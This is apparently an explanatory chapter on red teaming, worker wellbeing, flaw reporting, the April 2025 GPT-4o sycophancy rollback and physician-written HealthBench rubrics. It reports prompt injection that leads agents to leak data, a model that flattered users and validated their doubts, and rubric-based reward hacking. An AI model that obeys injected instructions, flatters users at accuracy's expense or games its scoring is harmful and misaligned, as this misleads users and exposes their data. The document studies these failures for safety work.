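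DALL-E 3 shows how a few discoveries can become a much larger test. Red teamers had found weaknesses involving misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI then built tests for some of these subjects in three steps:

1. It collected prompts that the red teamers had written.
2. GPT-4 used them as examples to write many more.
3. Another use of GPT-4 checked whether the language model that prepares requests for DALL-E refused each unacceptable prompt or changed it enough to make it safe.

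OpenAI can repeat a test like this for each new version without recruiting the original expert testers again. But the new prompts still resemble problems that people have already found, so a model that passes every test may still have a weakness that nobody has looked for. Ahmad and colleagues warn that results can also become outdated when the model or its safeguards change.

### What people do beside automated attackers

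Developers now automate much of the search for attacks as well as the later tests. In 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that attacks other OpenAI models. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The instructions might tell the model to send private data to a stranger.

GPT-Red is less effective when an attack develops over several turns of conversation, and it is limited with attacks hidden in images. OpenAI says human testers will continue to cover both areas (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company also plans to keep using outside testing organisations. Human red teamers at OpenAI are therefore likely to spend more time on long conversations, images and unfamiliar risks, and less on variations of known attacks.

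GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, or one in 2,000, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The article reports on an August update to the model's system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. The result is impressive, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, so the low failure rate does not show how the model would do against a person with a different approach.

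Human testing still took place on a large scale before GPT-Red. According to VentureBeat, the system card for GPT-5, released in 2025, described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers. That averages roughly 12 hours each, so most of them probably had a short assignment rather than a full-time job, though a small group could have worked much longer.

In other companies, people who don't specialize in red teaming may do the testing. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes industry teams in which policy analysts, subject experts and product managers share the work with AI researchers. Red teaming competes for time with their other duties before a product release. Automated tools can save these teams time, but someone still has to decide which risks matter for the product and whether a worrying answer is a real problem.

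### When the model can act

An agent is a model that can use tools to complete a task. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that can browse websites, run code in a terminal and connect to services such as Google Drive. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a harmful answer from a chatbot usually does damage only if someone acts on it.

This changes what a red teamer has to set up. A test may need a working email account, files, fake customer records and permissions. The tester has to consider every place the agent might read instructions from, not just the user's message. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, compares the job to a security assessment of an entire system and adds that the agent may help work out an attack on its own environment.

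The tester must also examine what the agent did, because its final message may give no sign that anything went wrong. Suppose an agent summarises a user's email correctly but also sends a copy to an outsider. A reviewer who reads only the summary would approve it. The record therefore has to include the files the agent opened, the tools it used and any changes it made. Ahmad and colleagues expected documentation to become more complicated for this reason.

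Reviewers of Anthropic's conversations often disagreed about whether a reply was harmful. Some judgements about agents may be easier. Reviewers could check, for example, whether an agent had sent a file without permission, though they might still disagree about how serious the breach was.

In a public competition in 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in about a month, more than 62,000 of which succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The successful attacks included unauthorised access to data and illegal financial transactions. In one example, an agent revealed a person's height, weight and diagnoses.

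That is a success rate of about 3.4%, which may sound low. But an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.034)ⁿ

which reaches about 50% after 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some agents are much harder to attack than others. The calculation still shows why a developer should report results for repeated attempts as well as single ones. It also helps to separate the results by type of tool, as VentureBeat reports that Anthropic has done, since an agent may be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another.

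Governments now also use competitions of this kind as a source of evidence. The US standards agency NIST describes a study in which its AI centre, the UK AI Security Institute, several leading laboratories and Gray Swan, a security company, examined attacks on AI agents. Competitions attract far more attackers than a laboratory could easily hire, but they mostly reward successful attacks, so they are less suited to careful work on a harm that is difficult to score.

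### The strain of the work

A red teamer has to imagine harmful material, ask for it and keep going until the model produces it, whereas a content moderator reviews material that other people have made. Pendse and colleagues argue that the red teamer's active role creates a separate risk of psychological harm. They point to a virtual-reality experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a computer character showed signs of stress, even though they knew the character was not real.

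*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 study of moderators, data labellers and red teamers. Nine of the 67 survey respondents and seven of the 22 interviewees did red teaming. One red teamer had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers wrote. Some workers reported moral injury, which is guilt or shame about taking part in something that violates one's beliefs. The researchers also found that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were at getting a model to produce harmful material.

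Red teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with such content, while most respondents overall spent 30 to 40 hours. Longer exposure was associated with poorer sleep among all respondents. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and respondents rated their sleep between fair and good. The survey included only nine red teamers, too few to show how common these problems are in the occupation.

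A more recent study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), assessed 20 South Koreans before and after a red-teaming session. All were studying at or had graduated from universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities. For 45 minutes, participants tried to make chatbots express the prejudice they had faced themselves.

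Participants' distress and negative emotions rose sharply. The average increase in distress was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers usually consider large. Participants also became more conscious of prejudice and thought less of their group, although their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as shame, a pounding heart or a feeling that their future would not go well.

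Fourteen participants nevertheless wanted more time, and some valued the chance to protect others from biased AI, so it is hard to treat enthusiasm as a sign that the work is safe. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from answering questions about discrimination or from the unfamiliar task. It also excluded applicants who showed signs of trauma, and unscreened people might react more strongly.

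Long-term evidence comes mainly from content moderators. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) found that about 26% of moderators in each of two samples had scores suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% had scores suggesting depression. In the US sample, moderators had much more severe PTSD symptoms than a comparison group of data labellers and technical support workers.

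This comparison suggests that disturbing content, or the conditions under which people review it, creates risks that are less common in ordinary data work. The figures can't be applied directly to red teamers, however, because moderators may see hundreds of graphic images or videos in a day, while many red teamers work with text for shorter periods.

### Protections and the evidence for them

Pendse and colleagues looked for useful practices in four professions that face similar difficulties.

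| Profession | Shared difficulty | Practice adapted for red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing a cruel character | Follow a routine for leaving the role, then discuss it with others |
| Therapists and social workers | Facing a constant supply of new harm | Vary the assignments and connect them to a wider purpose |
| Conflict photographers | Recording distressing events | Learn one's own warning signs and limit exposure when they appear |
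| Content moderators | Reviewing similar material repeatedly | Talk to trained peers and hear what the work has achieved |

Each suggestion is plausible, but its use in another profession does not show that it works for red teamers. For example, unlike an actor, who knows when the play will end, a red teamer may have to return to the same hateful character every day.

Some evidence suggests that support from colleagues helps. Pendse and colleagues cite a study by Spence and others in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Distress was also lower where mental health services were available, but people who used the services were not significantly less distressed. People who are already struggling have more reason to seek help, so this result doesn't show that the services failed. Similarly, talking to colleagues could appear more helpful than it is if distressed people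 withdraw from conversation.

Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who thought their workplace cared more about wellbeing had fewer symptoms of depression. Those who coped by avoiding their problems tended to do worse, including three months later. A supportive workplace may protect people, but depression can also make someone judge an employer more harshly.

All nine red teamers in Zhang's study had access to professional support, but only five had used it. Respondents across the three kinds of work rated the usefulness of such support 3.9 out of 5, slightly below the 4.1 they gave to disconnecting from work. One interviewee valued group therapy because others had similar experiences. Another considered workplace therapy a waste because it did not allow discussion of problems outside work.

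Distance from the harmful request may help too. One tester in the same study liked working from a prepared list because they hadn't come up with the prompts themselves. Practitioners in *PersonaTeaming* also felt more psychological distance when they worked through an invented character in the third person. These are individual impressions, and a prepared list has a drawback if it discourages testers from finding anything new.

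To protect people in its 2022 project, Anthropic gave clear warnings, encouraged breaks and let people choose their subjects. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. Anthropic paid them by the hour because quotas can add to stress, and they could talk to one another and the researchers on Slack.

Reviewers reported little distress in a wellbeing survey. On a scale from 0 to 4, their ratings averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for ashamed, compared with 1.73 for attentive. But the 49 responses were voluntary and came from only 15 people. They covered the review task, not the experience of the MTurk workers who made attacks. Anthropic also had no comparison group without the protections, so the reviewers might have felt much the same without them.

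Kim and colleagues offered participants a five-minute breathing exercise and a later discussion of the study. The exercise came after the second survey, so their results do not show whether it reduced distress. Giving the exercise to a random half of the participants before that survey would have tested this directly.

OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent for external testers. Informed consent is useful only if testers know what the work involves and can refuse it without losing income they need. Cohere offers its safety annotators hazard pay, which compensates them for the risk but does not reduce it.

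Access to protection also depends on the type of employment. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that volunteers and crowdworkers receive only the support an organiser chooses to provide. Contractors may lack health insurance, and confidentiality agreements can make them reluctant to discuss their work with outsiders. Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional organisation, similar to the US actors' union, that could negotiate paid recovery time and health benefits for people who move between companies.

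## Reporting weaknesses to engineers: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An annotator may find a weakness while red-teaming or comparing ordinary answers. The engineer who has to fix it did not see the conversation and usually has only the annotator's report to work from.

### What a useful report contains

In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while the developers who receive the reports wanted detail. The researchers' own form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. They designed it for outsiders, but an annotator's report needs much of the same information.

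Developers told the researchers that a report needs more than the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and runs on Anthropic's website, through an API and inside other companies' products. An engineer who tests the wrong combination may never see the failure. A session identifier lets the developer find the original conversation in its logs.

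Reporters use the form to describe severity for individuals and for society separately. Academic reviewers had pointed out that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, can look minor in one conversation but be severe across millions. They also doubted that a reporter could know whether training data or hidden instructions had caused a failure, so an engineer should treat any stated cause as a guess.

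One example rarely shows how common a failure is. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the DEF CON hacking conference where participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received a description of what the model was meant to do and had to prepare statistically valid reports. An independent panel settled disputes.

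### From an invented citation to a fix

Suppose an annotator asks for a study of how office lighting affects typing errors, and the model cites one that does not exist. Reporting only that "the model makes up sources" would be true but would not help an engineer much. A better report might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version 3.2, web chat, default settings, search switched off |
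| Full exchange | The request, the complete reply and a link to the session |
| Expected behaviour | Cite a real study, or admit to not knowing one |
| Observed behaviour | Cited a 2014 article that neither the journal's website nor a library catalogue lists |
| Frequency | 4 of 10 new conversations |
| Severity | Wastes one user's time; worse if many people copy such references |
| Related cases | Well-studied subject: 0 of 10. Another narrow subject: 6 of 10. Same request plus "say so if you don't know of one": 1 of 10 |

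The frequency matters because a model's answers vary. At a failure rate of 40%, an engineer who tried the request once would see nothing wrong 60% of the time and might close the report. An engineer who tried it three times would still miss the problem 22% of the time (0.6³). Ten conversations give only a rough estimate, since four failures in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

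The engineers could use this report to build a test that would measure the problem, though not fix it. They would write a few hundred requests for studies on narrow subjects and have a program look up every title.

To change the model itself, they could collect new comparisons between a reply that invents a study and one that admits to not knowing of any. The guidelines would have to require annotators to check that each source exists, because Anthropic's annotators often preferred replies with dead links.

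The last related case suggests a quicker remedy, which is to add a similar sentence to the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's first message. This takes effect at once, but the model might then deny knowing studies it does know, so the test should also include well-studied subjects.

### What changed in the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was published on 2 May and is more detailed.

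When OpenAI trains a model with reinforcement learning, it combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main signal gives a candid reply to a bad business plan 3 points more than a flattering one. Adding one change that favours flattery by 2 points leaves the candid reply ahead by 1, but adding two such changes puts the flattering reply ahead by 1.

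OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish how much weight it gave each signal or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

### The tests before release

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, using fixed sets of prompts to test areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, in which OpenAI recorded their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used ChatGPT.

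Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

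OpenAI therefore had to decide whether the testers' subjective doubts outweighed the good figures. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the version that won the A/B tests, called "HH", brought users back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. This account conflicts with OpenAI's statement that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, people had doubts and managers gave more weight to the figures.

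### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes ChatGPT telling one user, "you just said something deep as hell without flinching." The software developer Simon Willison highlighted a Reddit post by someone who had received praise from the model for a plan to sell excrement on a stick.

In more worrying replies, OpenAI says, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, many of them for personal advice. OpenAI admitted that this use had not been a primary focus.

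By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The problem may have begun before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders started receiving strange emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails are a reason not to assume that the earlier version was free of sycophancy, though they don't show what the model had told these people.

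### How preference data can reward agreement

Thumbs-up data can be biased because people may reward a reply for agreeing with them. Comparisons by paid annotators can have a similar bias. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project.

They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the annotator's choice:

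probability of choosing A over B = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. The number αᵢ measures the feature's influence, and σ is the same function that reward models use. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest influences, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, enough to turn an even choice into 56 to 44. The annotators also favoured truthful replies.

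In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They scored different kinds of reply with the preference model used to train Claude 2, which serves as a reward model. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

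Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained corrections to the sycophantic replies, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The researchers had made the test deliberately difficult by generating 4,096 sycophantic replies to each prompt and using a preference model to pick the best one. The results therefore show how people and preference models respond to unusually convincing sycophancy, not how often they reward the ordinary kind.

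A small bias in the reward can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mathematically. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with a user's false claim scores higher than every correction by the same gap. Ideal training would then change the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(gap/β)

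β is the size of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. If the original model agrees 20% of the time, the gap is one point and β is 1, the trained model agrees about 40% of the time. Halving β raises this to about 65%.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by giving publicly available reward models 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each prompt containing a wrong belief. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The same training process can therefore reduce sycophancy if the reward favours correction.

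The largest study of the human data suggests that annotators' preference for agreement is weaker than this research might imply. In the Meta paper *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is sycophantic only when the user needs correcting. They used a language model to judge the user's claim and how far each reply endorsed it. On a sample of 299 replies, the model's verdicts matched those of most human judges 92% of the time.

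| Dataset | People choosing | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Some of the gap in favour of agreement was legitimate, since people were right to prefer replies that agreed with valid factual claims. For those claims, the gap was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed much more when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points and Anthropic's data by 3.4, while Community Alignment favoured disagreement by 2.3.

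Sharma's analysis adjusted for other differences between the replies, but these gaps don't, so a more agreeable reply may have won because it was clearer or more complete. Even appropriate agreement can cause trouble in training, because a reward model trained on many examples where users make valid claims may learn that agreeing with users is good in general.

Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to OpenAI's thumbs data, since ordinary users judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse, because people who hold a mistaken belief are likely to reward a reply that shares it. They did not test this. Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote their own prompts but showed only a small preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, so the wording of the task and the choice of people may matter as much as whether people judge replies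 to their own prompts.

Sycophancy can also come from outside the preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

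### Weighing testers' doubts against favourable figures

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI had used user approval to help train the model and then relied on it to decide whether to release the model. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test. The offline evaluations could not correct for this because none of them tracked sycophancy. The expert testers judged by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than the small number of testers might suggest.

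A published test could have made the report that the model "felt slightly off" more precise. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had asked five AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, adding that the user either really liked or really disliked the text. The assistants praised the same text more when told that the user liked it, though the user's opinion should not have affected the feedback. A tester who ran such prompts on both the old and new versions of GPT-4o could have given the managers a number to consider alongside the A/B results.

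One case can't show how often testers are right. OpenAI did not say how many testers had doubts, or whether they had raised similar ones about earlier updates that caused no trouble. Suppose testers object to 10 updates out of 50, and two of those 10 turn out to be harmful. Blocking all 10 would prevent two bad releases and delay eight good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm and the delays would be. A developer can estimate how often testers object, and how often they are right, only if it records their objections before each release and checks them afterwards.

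The public heard about this failure because it was conspicuous. People might never notice a change that made a model slightly too agreeable on medical questions, so this episode is little help in estimating how many similar problems go undetected.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, adjust its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let more users test models before release. The second account went further:

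- OpenAI would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and improve its other tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and might invite volunteers to try some models early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

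There is evidence that OpenAI kept the promise about evaluations. Its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included sycophancy results. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes them. On a fixed set of prompts where a lower score is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

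OpenAI later added an evaluation of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, described in its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The addendum also describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, which OpenAI said reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

OpenAI chose and ran these tests itself. The results also can't show whether the company would now hold back a popular model because a few testers disliked its behaviour, which was the promise that mattered most in April. The LessWrong reviewer welcomed the improvement but worried that training a model to avoid obvious flattery could, in the longer term, teach it a subtler kind that users don't notice.

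## Writing scoring criteria: the physicians of HealthBench

Developers increasingly pay experts to write rubrics (scored lists of criteria for an answer) as well as, or instead of, choosing between answers.

In a 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine, which 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, the journalist Josh Dzieza writes that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advert, which is one reason AI companies began paying professionals to write down what makes one good.

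A rubric is also easier to reuse than a comparison, because it can score any answer to its prompt, including ones the model has not written yet. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that training a reward model takes a great many comparisons. Rubrics can help even in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that this check does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

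### How OpenAI and the physicians built the test

HealthBench tests how well language models answer questions about health. OpenAI released it in May 2025 with a paper by Arora, Wei and colleagues. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries took part. Together they covered 26 specialties and 49 languages.

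The test contains 5,000 simulated conversations in which the user is either a clinician or a member of the public. Language models generated some of them, and others came from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. The subjects include emergencies, questions with no certain answer and requests that leave out information the model needs. The model only has to reply to the user's last message (HLTH, 2025).

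Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, producing 48,562 different criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), one criterion awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. In the roughly 3,500 conversations the paper studied, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of criteria described something to avoid.

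Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, accuracy for 33% and communication for 8%, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without explaining why one mattered more than another or linking them to medical evidence. A later test, HealthBench Professional, partly addresses this objection. Its 525 cases are based on clinicians' own queries, and at least three physicians reviewed each one, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

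In *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026), researchers checked that test's 1,135 criteria against medical guidelines. They set aside 150 that weren't clinical, such as those about formatting. Guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985 (89%) and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the checking, and the researchers allowed for an error rate of up to 3%. The result suggests that physicians mostly asked for the right things. It doesn't settle the objection about weights, because a guideline can recommend a step without showing whether it deserves 5 points or 7.

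### Scoring one answer

Suppose a parent asks whether to give leftover antibiotics to a two-year-old with a cold. A physician might write this (invented) rubric.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat colds | +7 |
| Tells the parent to get urgent help if the child struggles to breathe | +5 |
| Suggests rest and plenty to drink | +3 |
| Recommends a cold remedy meant for adults | −6 |

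One answer explains that antibiotics don't work on colds, suggests rest and plenty to drink, and recommends half an adult cold tablet at bedtime. It earns 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 points. HealthBench divides the points earned by the most an answer could earn:

score = points earned / sum of the positive points = 4 / (7 + 5 + 3) = 4/15 ≈ 0.27

The −6 doesn't appear in the denominator because an answer earns no points for avoiding a fault. An answer that only recommended the adult remedy would score −6/15, or −0.4. HealthBench allows negative scores for single answers but keeps the average over all conversations between 0 and 1.

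OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to grade each answer against one criterion at a time. Given the conversation and the answer, the model marks the criterion as met or not met, with no partial credit.

Scores for separate criteria also show what kind of mistake a model makes. Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Some rubrics listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to check for, and 22.2% of the overviews graded with them contained that claim.

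### How closely the grader matched the physicians

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met particular criteria, and compared their verdicts with the grader's. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains. For the verdict "met", the calculation is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b)

where a is the number of criteria that both the physician and the grader marked as met, and b is the number that only one of them did. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent figure for "not met".

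Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader that marks every criterion as met scores poorly. If a physician marks 80 of 100 criteria as met and the grader marks all 100, they agree on 80%. But F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so macro-F1 is only 0.44.

Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison on 3,000 examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 between physicians. The grader therefore did about as well as another physician would have, but the physicians often disagreed even though the answers were divided into criteria. If both verdicts were equally common, 0.681 would correspond to agreement on about 68% of criteria.

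*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why the physicians disagreed. Differences between physicians, between criteria, and in how particular physicians treated particular criteria left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so the researchers could not tell lasting differences of opinion from momentary inconsistency.

The choice of grader may also affect a model's score. OpenAI reported 0.60 for its o3 model, while Inspect Evals measured 0.505 on 250 conversations with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as grader. On a set of especially hard conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.02 in OpenAI's paper and 0.205 in the Inspect Evals test. The smaller samples may explain part of these gaps, but comparing HealthBench scores from different graders is still risky.

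### Using the score as a reward

HealthBench only measures models, but rubrics can also be used to train them. The developer uses the rubric score as the reward in reinforcement learning, in place of the reward model's score used in RLHF. Gunjal and colleagues used the GRPO algorithm, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in their case). Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

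Here are four answers to the parent's question.

| Answer | Points | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pieces of good advice | 15 | 1.00 | +0.42 |
| All three, plus the adult cold remedy | 9 | 0.60 | +0.02 |
| Only that antibiotics do not treat colds | 7 | 0.47 | −0.12 |
| The answer scored earlier | 4 | 0.27 | −0.32 |

Training would make the complete and safe answer much more likely. It would also make a complete answer with dangerous advice slightly more likely, and a brief but safe answer less likely. Good advice can offset bad advice because the formula adds all the points together.

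The physician could correct this by raising the penalty from 6 points to 10. The complete but dangerous answer would then score 0.33, below the new average of 0.45, and the brief answer would score just above that average. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, has weights chosen for this purpose. An answer gains 6 points for passing one of its safety criteria and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for poor formatting.

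Even with larger penalties, adding up points can give an answer credit for a step that depends on an earlier one it failed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) discusses this problem as "false credit propagation". For example, an answer might recommend the wrong drug and still gain points for explaining how often to take it. One remedy is to record which criteria depend on others and withhold the later points when an earlier criterion isn't met.

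*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that never goes below zero. It gives points for avoiding a fault and divides by the sum of all the points, ignoring minus signs. The answer that scored 4/15 would get (7 + 3)/(7 + 5 + 3 + 6) = 10/21, or 0.48. Answers to the same prompt stay in the same order as under HealthBench's formula, so the complete but dangerous answer would still score higher than the brief one.

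### Does training on rubrics work?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Few human-written rubrics existed, so they used language models to write rubrics from reference answers. In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points. On HealthBench, the model trained this way did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than one trained with a grader that had no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it did up to 7% better.

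A smaller experiment tested whether physicians' rubrics were better than a model's. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| A grader's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
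| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', but only when the model had a reference answer. Rubrics written without one were only 0.3 points better than comparing each answer directly with a reference. Experts may therefore be able to write good answers and let a model draft some of the criteria.

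The main HealthBench result has a weakness, because GPT-4o mini graded the answers both during training and in the final test, so the model may have learned what that grader would accept. This can't explain the improvement on GPQA-Diamond, where the score depends on choosing the correct option.

*ClinAlign* (2026) gives stronger evidence for involving physicians. It compared training a model on rubrics drafted by a language model with training it on physicians' revisions of those rubrics. On one of two HealthBench measures, the score rose from 40.6 to 46.9 with the drafts and to 51.0 with the revisions. The revisions added less on the other measure, where the score rose from 5.2 to 21.2 with the drafts and to 22.9 with the revisions. Rubrics that a model derived from a set of general health principles did about as well as the physicians' revisions, at 51.1 and 24.4.

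### What a rubric writer does

Dzieza interviewed a woman he calls Katya, who had worked as a journalist and in content marketing before she joined a project run by Mercor, where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote requests that a user might send to a chatbot, an ideal answer to each one, and then a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

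Clinicians worked in the same order for *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026). They wrote ideal answers to five medical tasks, derived 184 criteria from them (about 37 per task) and had colleagues review the criteria. They started from a clinician's answer so that the criteria would not simply describe what a model tends to write.

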